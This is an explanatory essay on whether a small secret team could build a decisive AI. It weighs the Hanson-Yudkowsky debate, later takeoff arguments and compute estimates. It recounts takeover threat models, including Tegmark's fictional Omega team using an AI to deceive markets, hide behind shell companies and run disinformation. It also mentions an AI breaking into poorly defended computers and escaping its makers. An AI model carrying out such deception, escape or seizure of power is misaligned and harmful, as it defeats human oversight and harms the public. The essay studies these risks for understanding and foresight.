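# Secret AI projects run by small teams: security risks, public awareness and oversight

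## What is meant by a decisive AI project in a basement

A decisive AI project "in a basement" is a scenario from the debate about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). A few people secretly build an AI system powerful enough to determine what happens next, and the rest of the world finds out too late to do much about it. Some writers mean a literal basement, where a handful of programmers work with modest computers. Others mean a closed-off team inside a well-known company, or a government programme that most of the government has never heard of. These situations are so different that a fact that rules out one may not rule out the others.

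### How developers make an AI system

Whether a small team could secretly build a decisive AI system depends largely on how much calculating power, loosely called "compute", the system would need. Large amounts of compute require buildings, electricity and money, which a team cannot easily hide. Developers build a modern AI system by training a program, called a model. They let the model attempt a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, then slightly adjust the numbers inside it so that its next attempt is better. They repeat this an enormous number of times on specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

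Training an AI model produces a long file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies that file and has enough chips can run the model without training it. The developer may sell access to the model or keep it for its own staff, who can use it to write code or run experiments. Such use inside the organisation is usually called internal deployment. The leading companies now have some unreleased models, which the public cannot use and may not know about.

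The most important internal use is recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do the same. The British mathematician Irving Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat every human at intellectual activities would also design better machines than humans can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The end point would be superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans in virtually every field.

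### Where the phrase comes from

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that one project would overtake everybody else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts ("foom" is slang for the sudden rise). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. UberTool plans to spend millions on speeding up this cycle. It may sell some minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance and, if nothing would, why anyone should believe the same story about a small team of AI minds. Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was new, since an AI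 could redesign the thing that does the improving.

In June 2011, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had stolen from someone else. In his account, a programming team much like those of the time gains a few deep insights, combines them with published science, goes down to its basement for a while, and comes up with an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson restated this as something that starts out very small and soon outcompetes the entire rest of the world. He granted that the scenario had a small chance of being right, enough for somebody to work on, and disputed only that it was the most likely course of events.

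The exact motion, which Hanson recorded in his summary, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, was that the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs. Before the debate, 45 audience members sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, the counts were 32 and 33, so it seems the debate's clearest effect was to leave about twenty people undecided.

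The idea involved secrecy from the start. An audience member asked whether the basement team would release nothing until it had the system that would take over the world. Yudkowsky agreed, saying, "We were not planning to have any windows in the basement." The audience laughed, but he had just told them that his own organisation, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), planned to keep its most important insights private. So the basement was at first partly a serious plan, for people who thought that somebody would build such a system and preferred that it be somebody careful. Two years later, in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he allowed that the project did not have to be "in MIRI's basement".

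### One project far ahead of the rest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the worry more formally in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chooses. The lead is the time the next-best developer needs to reach the leader's current level, and its value depends on the speed of progress. A six-month lead matters far more if six months of progress turn a useful assistant into a superintelligence than if they bring a modest improvement. One commenter on Hanson's summary noted that the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb four years after the United States, and that four years would be a long time for an intelligence explosion to run.

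Readers of the book disagreed about what counts as "decisive". In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group that the researcher Katja Grace (2014) ran, one participant offered the example of the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men with superior technology faced millions. Others objected that the Spaniards also had smallpox and many local allies on their side. Years later, another reader answered that an AI might find allies too. The first participant also proposed the early American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Grace replied that the United States might have dominated the world that way, but that it would have been hard for any small group within the project to do so. A technology can be decisive for the country that owns it without being decisive for the small group who understand it, because others guard it, fund it and give the orders.

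### The story of the Omega team

The best-known version of the scenario is the fictional story that opens physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AGI achieved internally* (Thompson, 2023) reprints most of the story, with a switch that lets readers replace the invented team with OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The chief executive of a company that earns its money from other products has picked a research group, the Omegas, to build a general AI called Prometheus, whose one extraordinary skill is programming AI systems. Their colleagues take them for likeable dreamers. They start Prometheus on a Friday morning, while their families believe they are on a company retreat. By two in the afternoon it has reached its fifth version, and by nightfall the tenth is ready to earn money on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, under the names of thousands of people who do not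 exist. Soon this brings in about a million dollars a day, so the team never has to ask the finance chief for cash. The Omegas then set up a media company, whose cartoons supposedly come from independent studios in places like Yakutsk, where few journalists will check. After three months it takes in over $100 million a day. Shell companies put up data centres whose own staff do not know what the machines compute, and engineers work from research reports that they believe colleagues at another site wrote. The public enjoys a run of wonderful inventions and some excellent news channels without knowing that they all have the same owner. By the end, national governments have withered, and an alliance of the Omegas' companies runs the planet.

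The story is useful because it is specific, though it has no value as evidence and includes several steps only because the plot needs them. The Omegas are a small team, but they have a custom-built computer cluster, a rich employer and rented cloud servers, so they are not literally working in a basement. Their secrecy is also incomplete. Outsiders speculate that the media company has strong AI, and the Omegas spend part of their revenue on disinformation to keep them from finding out for certain.

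### Four claims in one scenario

The scenario combines four claims: the team is small, it works in secret, its system is decisive, and outsiders find out too late. Each can be true while the others are false.

A small project can be one with few people or one with few resources. Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* describes a project that is small in both senses, with a single AI system and a small supporting team starting from resources that are tiny on a global scale (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). AI now makes it possible for a project to have few people but vast resources. The blog post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a very small team of scientists directing thousands of AI workers with a colossal compute budget, which would require more computers than a basement could hold.

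A project can hide its existence, its system's capabilities, or its intentions. The Omegas did not hide their existence. Their colleagues knew them by name but had no idea how close they were. Satellites can locate a large data centre, but according to the same post, centres serving weak models to customers look very similar to those running powerful internal agents, so it is much easier to hide what a system can do than to hide the construction of a data centre.

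To count as decisive, the system must have an advantage big enough for either the team or the AI itself to dominate the world. In Tegmark's story, the team stays in charge throughout and takes elaborate precautions to stop the machine from escaping. In the version Yudkowsky made familiar, the AI takes over, and the team is the first to be surprised. The two outcomes require different defences.

Whether a government learns of a project too late depends on how long it needs to respond. If it finds out one month before the critical step, it has enough time if it can act within a week, but not if it must first pass a new law.

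A story that requires all four claims is less likely than any one of them. If each claim had a 50 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of all four being true would be about 6 percent. But the claims are not independent, because very fast progress would make a system more likely to be decisive and its discovery more likely to be late. There would also be reason to worry without all four, since a secret programme with a decisive system and ten thousand employees would be no less alarming than a small one.

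### Who is unaware, and of what

"Everyone else learns of it only afterwards" covers people who would learn at quite different times. Colleagues in the same building may find out first, or rival companies that hire one of the staff. Foreign intelligence services may well know before the public at home does. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists the likelihood that these services would discover the project as a reason to doubt that secrecy would work, or that governments would see much point in it. Its author would also be surprised if all the important decision-makers in a government were well informed about a project that their government was protecting for national security reasons. The legislature that approves the funding might not know about the project even if a few officials knew everything about it.

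People might also hear about an intelligence explosion without believing it. The post imagines an AI researcher announcing online that one has begun. Readers might well dismiss the announcement because they have seen so many excited claims about AI. Even people who follow the subject closely could be caught off guard. If companies keep releasing models at the usual intervals while internal progress speeds up, each release will be a bigger jump than the last, so progress that seems smooth to insiders will seem abrupt to everyone else. The post concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning. One commenter was less worried because, if only one or two firms could achieve one, outsiders would at least know whom to watch.

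### Three forms of the scenario

In the strict sense, a basement project is a small, secret team that builds a decisive AI system without large facilities. This is the most demanding form, because the team must have few resources as well as few members. The idea still has defenders. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a new kind of algorithm to rise suddenly to superintelligence with very little compute, and does not think this requires recursive self-improvement. He reports that most AI safety researchers consider the classic scenario somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified.

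A closed group is a few people inside a known company who are the only ones who control or know about its strongest AI system. The Omegas are an example. The group has to be small, but the company may employ thousands of people and own data centres that anyone can photograph.

A secret state programme is a government project hidden from the public, from most officials or from other countries. In 2011 Yudkowsky was not much afraid of this. He said that nothing happens when governments try to develop AI, though this might change over the next few decades. But one commenter on Hanson's summary argued that Hanson's case against the basement scenario does not apply to nation-states, which start with a large portion of the world's research resources and keep secrets better. Another said that size and money had let the US National Security Agency build up a lead in secret and keep it. By 2025 planning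 for such a programme had become detailed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) has chapters on the project's ownership and funding, counterintelligence and chain of command.

| Form | Small team | Secret | Decisive system | Outsiders learn too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basement project | Needed, in people and in resources | Needed; the team's very existence may be unknown | Needed, from a tiny starting point | Needed; almost everyone is an outsider |
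| Closed group | Needed only for the circle that knows or controls | Needed for what the system can do, not for the company | Needed, against rival companies and governments | Needed; outsiders include most of the company's staff |
| Secret state programme | Not needed | Needed towards at least one of: public, officials, other countries | Needed, against other states | Needed, but at different times for legislature, public and rivals |

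For each kind of evidence, we should therefore ask which of the four claims it makes more or less likely, and for which of the three forms. For instance, proof that a decisive system needs an enormous data centre would nearly rule out the basement project, but it would hardly affect the odds for a closed group whose employer already owns one.

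## Arguments over whether a small team could get there first

The debate over whether a small team could build powerful AI first began when there was little to measure, so both sides drew on evidence from the brain, economic history and the AI projects of the day. They disagreed mainly about what makes a mind powerful. A small team might get there first if the answer is mostly a few deep ideas, but it has little chance against everybody else if a mind needs millions of separate skills and facts.

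### Yudkowsky's case for a local jump

In the 2011 debate, whose transcript appears in the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from the size of the human genome that the brain is a simpler artefact than Windows Vista, though it uses its complexity far better. He put the genome at about 750 megabytes and said that at least 90 percent of it is probably junk, while the rest has to specify the whole body as well as the brain. He took the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect as one insight of typical size, and guessed that researchers needed about ten more to build a working artificial mind. He admitted that this was largely intuition, and nobody has found a way to count the insights needed in advance.

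Yudkowsky also thought that small changes to a brain can have enormous effects. Humans and chimpanzees diverged about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much new brain machinery. Human brains have almost the same areas as chimpanzee brains but are about four times as large. Yet chimpanzees have developed no science and play almost no part in the economy. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from the 2008 debate, he guessed that one improvement had led to another in our ancestors, as when getting better at modelling others helped them model themselves. He expected one AI project to cross a similar threshold. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he added that everyone else would still be doing research with brains they could not modify.

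The next step in the argument is that gains compound. Let *y* be a system's ability and *t* be time. If outside researchers improve the system at a constant rate *m*, then *y* = *mt*, and ability rises in a straight line. If the system improves itself at a rate proportional to its current ability, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and ability grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest. Yudkowsky thought the real curve might be even steeper. He compared it to a pile of uranium, where the reaction dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, and runs away if it causes more than one. For growth to stay smooth and moderate, returns would have to diminish at almost exactly the right rate, which he considered very unlikely.

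More hardware could allow an AI that was improving itself too slowly to matter to start improving rapidly. It might rent many computers or break into badly defended ones. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times faster at finding improvements, every later improvement would also run on the added hardware.

Finally, Yudkowsky thought that the project would need little from the outside economy. The AI projects he knew wrote most of their own code and borrowed only published libraries, so a project that cut itself off would lose far less than a country that stopped trading. A few programmers could teach the system at first, and it could learn from the internet later. He suspected that a correctly programmed 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as formidable as a human one.

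Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would work just as well if the AI's rise took two years instead of a week. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". The basement project therefore needs either great speed or good security, and a slower rise makes its success depend more on people keeping the secret.

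### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson thought that a mind resembles a city more than a machine. New York is powerful because millions of people there do millions of different things. Someone could build a better-designed city in the desert, but few New Yorkers would move to it. He expected a mind's power to come from a great deal of useful content in the same way. He cited Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, an AI program whose design Yudkowsky admired. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. Hanson thought that a new AI in a basement would know almost nothing, so it would need an almost inconceivable advantage in learning to catch up with the rest of the world, let alone pass it.

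Hanson doubted, based on economic history, that such advantages are common. Studies of innovation attribute most of its value to many small improvements. He counted only three events in the last few million years that suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains became less concentrated each time. Humans displaced their closest rivals, while farming spread about half through farmers taking over territory and half through their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early, but it did not take over the world.

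Hanson's best example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who came closer than anyone to carrying out the UberTool plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also require thousands of small insights that accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

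A local team also has to outgrow everybody else at once. If it has thirty insights that its rivals lack, the rivals probably have thirty of their own, and all of these leak, so the team's net advantage may be small. A single team can pull well ahead only when one insight matters far more than the others. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected something like the path from gears to the steam engine to the railway, with various people improving various technologies over decades or centuries.

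Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept confusing the question of whether a vastly better mind was possible with the question of whether one project would build it first. I think both the complaint and Hanson's answer to it have some merit.

Hanson agreed that machines might become far more capable than people and that the economy might grow much faster as a result. He denied only that the gains would stay in one place. In Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, Hanson put the chance of a single AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, and Yudkowsky at over 10 percent.

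Later events partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Large language models (LLMs), which developers first train to predict text, have a fairly compact design that works for a great many tasks, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But they also need an enormous amount of human writing and very large data centres, which fits Hanson's picture of a city better than a project in a basement.

### Christiano's objection: a weaker version comes first

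The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an objection that applies even if a powerful new method exists. Before anyone builds a system that can transform the world, somebody will probably build a worse one that is still useful. People will pay for it, investors will notice and rivals will copy it, so many well-funded groups will be working on the technology by the time the transformative system arrives. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. According to *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, life in such a world would be very strange well before AI became superhuman.

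This is a strong objection to the basement project, whose team would have to skip the weaker version or forgo the money it could bring. The objection has less force against a closed group, because a company with other income can use the weaker version internally and say nothing. The weaker version still comes first, but outsiders do not see it.

### Byrnes's restatement

By 2025 LLMs had made Christiano's picture the usual one. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, defended the older picture in *Foom & Doom 1*. His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and Byrnes regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The instructions for building it fit into a small genome, yet it enabled humans to invent farming, science, computers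 and rockets without any change to its design. He argues that a very powerful and fairly simple learning method therefore exists, and that researchers have yet to discover it, since nobody knows how the cortex works.

He guesses that about one consumer gaming GPU (the graphics chip in a PC) might be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten professional AI chips and finish a training run in perhaps a couple of weeks. That many chips would still be cheap and nearly impossible to track. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could use it.

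His boldest estimate is that, once the new kind of AI first does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research. A team of ten could do that in three years at most. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, which envisages millions of person-years for the same progress. He allows zero to two years of calendar time, and does not rule out that a single training run could make all of that progress within a week.

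LLMs became useful early because they imitate human text. An AI that learned as a brain does would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the work would go into reaching human level. Passing it would take little more, since developers could then add more artificial neurons, run the system faster and make copies. They might not even use the system internally before it became superintelligent, because they would still be testing it.

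Some argue that somebody would already have found such a method. Byrnes replies that people sometimes overlook valuable ideas for years, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, though he concedes that this is rare for technologies with extreme profit potential. Others expect LLMs to discover the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts it, and adds that even if they did, his concern would be the world after the discovery. He replies to Christiano that a gradual rise needs a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive things but holds it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Byrnes cannot think of one, and he argues that researchers who did get stuck could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

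Several commenters on the post proposed bottlenecks. One suggested that the brain might depend on about twenty separate innovations, each hard to find. The commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, so each innovation must have been useful when it appeared, and an AI with half of them should be useful too. Byrnes answered that such an AI would do nothing that LLMs cannot already do, so nobody would be impressed until the work was almost finished. Another reader supported him, arguing that if you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece.

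Another commenter expected an inefficient version to appear first on a very large cluster, and to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also questioned the AlphaZero example, estimating that going from a skilled human's level at Go to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power, which is much easier to supply with a data centre than with a single chip. Another critic doubted that there is any great secret to how the cortex works, because several quite different designs for language models perform about equally well, which suggests that scale matters more than design.

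The cortex proves that a mind can learn a great deal from modest resources. It is much weaker evidence of how soon people will work out how it does so, or of whether they will discover the parts in an order that produces a sudden jump. Byrnes's figures for computing power and person-years are guesses, as he says, and the basement scenario depends on both.

### Byrnes's premise and the record of 2026

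Byrnes's argument also depends on the premise that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, whatever data, training or tools developers add. He did not defend this premise, but wrote that we would probably find out quite soon. If it is false, the companies with the largest data centres may build superintelligence before any new method matters.

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, to show that a problem can stay unsolved despite fame and a million-dollar prize, even if its solution turns out to be elegant. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Anthropic's LLM, Claude, tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, according to the company's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The model improved a related result, raising the proven share of the relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6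 percent to at least 67.2 percent. But the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

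The proof counts heavily against one of Byrnes's reasons for his premise, that LLMs get their power almost entirely from imitation and so are naturally limited to existing human knowledge. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to imitate. In March, the computer scientist Donald Knuth also reported that Claude had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). Byrnes's forecast that LLMs would remain a convenience for researchers, comparable to a search engine, looks wrong too.

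The premise could still be right. A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, but most projects have no such check. Alpöge also said that he guided Claude's approach until near the end, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Byrnes's own example of something LLMs would never do was to found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without any human help, and a proof does not settle whether they can.

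His original point about hidden solutions also still holds, since mathematicians had looked for this proof for 167 years. But given how it was found, a company with a powerful unreleased model now seems more likely than a few people with a gaming PC to discover a compact recipe for intelligence, if one exists. Small teams would become important again only afterwards, if the recipe got out and was as cheap to use as Byrnes expects.

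### When a front-runner gains a decisive advantage

Nick Bostrom's analysis in *Superintelligence* applies to any leading project, large or small. He compares how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival with how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, others have time to catch up. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen, because competing technology projects are often about that far apart.

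How long the takeoff lasts depends on the system's rate of improvement, which Bostrom writes as the effort that goes into improving the system divided by its resistance to improvement. Most people who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs think that resistance is high but that AI researchers will supply even more effort. Byrnes thinks that resistance will be low for the right method, so a small team's effort is enough. Bostrom also marks a crossover, after which the system itself contributes most of the effort. Katja Grace noted in her reading group on Bostrom's book that before this point most improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving at a similar speed.

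Bostrom estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied in the reading group that even this would leave it with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed that very fast changes could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they came as a surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Cotton-Barratt and Ord likewise expect a slow takeoff to leave several powerful parties, because developers would license their systems and competitors would have time to improve their own.

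Kokotajlo disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. But he argued that at several points in the last 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Germany in 1939, for instance, would have beaten the combined armies of 1910. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough. A project can build such a lead without out-inventing the rest of the world, because it can use everything others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. He thought leaks and spying would not speed up by the same factor, since they depend on people. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage this way at 30 percent or more.

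Kokotajlo later realised that in this argument he had mistaken a lead in discoveries for a lead in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration in research comes from published work that helps both projects, the lead in time even shrinks. Christiano had already made a different objection, that a project that refuses to sell its inventions has less money for computers than one that sells them. He found it more plausible that a major power could pull ahead, so the argument works better for a secret state programme than for a company.

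### A simple model of the lead

A little arithmetic shows how much these assumptions matter. Let the leader be *L* months ahead, and measure all progress in months of research at the ordinary pace. The leader now uses its AI to speed up its own research *s* times for *t* months. It makes *st* months of progress while its rival makes *t*, so its effective lead becomes

*L* + (*s* − 1)*t*.

If a team starts with a six-month lead and gets a fivefold speed-up that lasts six months, the gap grows to 6 + 4 × 6 = 30 months. The AI does not have to do all the research, because in this model any *s* above 1 widens the gap. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term "recursive self-improvement" even to cases where humans still do almost all of the work.

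The lead reaches 30 months only if nothing leaks, the rival never speeds up and the leader has all the computing power it can use. If half of the leader's extra progress leaks to the rival, the lead falls to 18 months. Limits on computing power can have a larger effect. If half of all research time goes into waiting for experiments to run, and AI speeds up only the other half, a month's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 months. The overall speed-up is then about 1.67 instead of 5, and the lead grows only from 6 months to 10.

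Copying affects the lead differently. After six months, the rival reaches the point where the leader began to accelerate. If it then gets the same fivefold speed-up, it can do 30 months of ordinary research in the next six. The leader's systems are still 30 months of ordinary research better, but the leader has only six months to use that advantage.

| What happens during and after the six months | Gap in ordinary research months | Calendar months the rival needs to close it |
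|---|---|---|
| No leaks, rival stays at the ordinary pace | 30 | 30 |
| Half of the extra progress leaks | 18 | 18 |
| Half of research time waits for computers | 10 | 10 |
| Both of these limits apply | 8 | 8 |
| Rival gets the same speed-up six months later | 30 | 6 |
| Rival steals everything at the end and can use it at once | 0 | 0 |

In the model, a closed group inside a leading company has the advantage because it starts with a positive *L* and already has the computers. A basement team normally starts behind. If it is two years behind, *L* is −24, and it needs six months at five times its rivals' pace just to catch up, while those rivals have more chips and probably better AI assistants. It can overcome this disadvantage only by finding a method that makes its rivals' head start irrelevant, as Byrnes expects somebody to do.

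## Measurements of the computing power, money and staff required

A basement team would start behind mainly because it has so few chips. Outsiders can estimate the difference in computing power from satellite images, company disclosures and published training runs. These estimates are rough, but they put the largest data centres at tens of thousands of times the computing power of a basement, and no plausible error could account for a difference that large.

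### What the largest developers use

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives a slower rate of 3.5-fold a year, the product of 2.6-fold growth in spending and 1.35-fold growth in operations per dollar. If Epoch AI's trend has continued since Grok 4, the largest runs now use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the largest run may be much larger than the largest known one.

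Training compute has not grown steadily. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it was getting large returns from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI did not expect the drop to last, since developers were also scaling up post-training rapidly.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates to put the cost of the most expensive known training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023. This counts only the share of the hardware's life that the run uses up, and owning the hardware costs far more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the capital cost of the Memphis data centre of that name at $35.8 billion. The data centre has the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100s (the H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, is now a common unit of measurement).

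In September 2026 Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in operation, with 946 megawatts of IT power (the electricity available to its computing hardware). By November a site that Amazon and Anthropic run at New Carlisle had passed it, with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of these power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

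Staff are harder to count, though author lists give some idea. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The GPT-3 paper of 2020 had 31 authors, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 had more than 3,000. These lists include people with minor roles, but it is plausible that a handful of people can find an important idea and that turning it into a frontier system takes far more people.

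Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational supply of AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A secret state programme might therefore take over existing chips instead of building a conspicuous new site.

### A year of computing in a basement

Suppose a team runs 50 accelerators, the specialised chips that data centres use, on 100 kilowatts. That allows two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and the cooling. A large American house often has a connection of 200 amps at 240 volts, or 48 kilowatts, so the team already needs an unusual basement. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. The year's total is

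50 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

At that rate, the team would need about 800 years to train Grok 4.

Newer chips do more work per watt. The figures for Colossus 2 imply about 850 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent. If cooling and other overheads add 40 percent, 100 kilowatts can power about 84 H100-equivalents, and the yearly total rises to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Grok 4 would still take more than 450 years. At Colossus 2's average cost of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, the installation would cost about $2.7 million. Many people could afford that, so the limit is the amount of computing it provides.

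In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI would need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. Google's PaLM, among the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a thousandth is about 2.5 × 10²¹. One gaming GPU that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish the training in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or a little under ten months.

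| Training run | FLOP | One gaming GPU | 50 accelerators | All of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's brain-like AI (a guess) | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 10 months | 35 hours | 6 seconds |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 100 years | 6 months | 12 minutes |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 800 years | 4 years | 1.6 hours |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 years | 800 years | 13 days |

The table is a simple calculation that ignores memory limits (GPT-3 would not fit on a gaming GPU) and assumes that a million chips work together as efficiently as fifty, which they do not. It shows that Byrnes's claim is consistent with a project in a literal basement, but not that the claim is true, because nobody has built the kind of AI he has in mind. If he is right, training that needs little computing power would help large companies too, and the team's only protection would be that they do not know its method.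 A company that knew the method and had a Colossus 2 could in principle try out some 20,000 versions in the 35 hours that the basement team needs for one run.

### How quickly the same ability gets cheaper

If no such method turns up, the team could wait for ordinary methods to improve. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and comparing how much compute methods from different years need to reach it. They cannot rely on a single test over long periods, because models soon score near the top of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many tests into one numerical scale for both model ability and test difficulty.

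*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares three estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance halves: 8 months from Epoch AI, 6 months implied by a guess from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from a study by Gundlach and colleagues. At these rates, the compute needed to match a training run like Grok 4's would fall to the updated basement's yearly total in about four and a half to six years. By then, the leading developers would long since have moved on to more capable systems.

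Even this may be too generous, because many improvements help only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the gain in an earlier estimate, which found that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured the loss in efficiency. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature for less than a further tenfold. Most of the remainder came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, so someone with only a few chips would have gained much less than 22,000-fold.

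In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a gaming GPU can perform in little more than a day. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains hardly interact, so they multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At this pace, it would be nearly ten years before a basement project could train a model like Grok 4.

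Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by preventing the failures that come with size, which made very large runs possible. That doesn't help a team whose runs are small. Improvements in data help such a team more, because anyone can download the improved text collections and small models benefit most from careful data selection.

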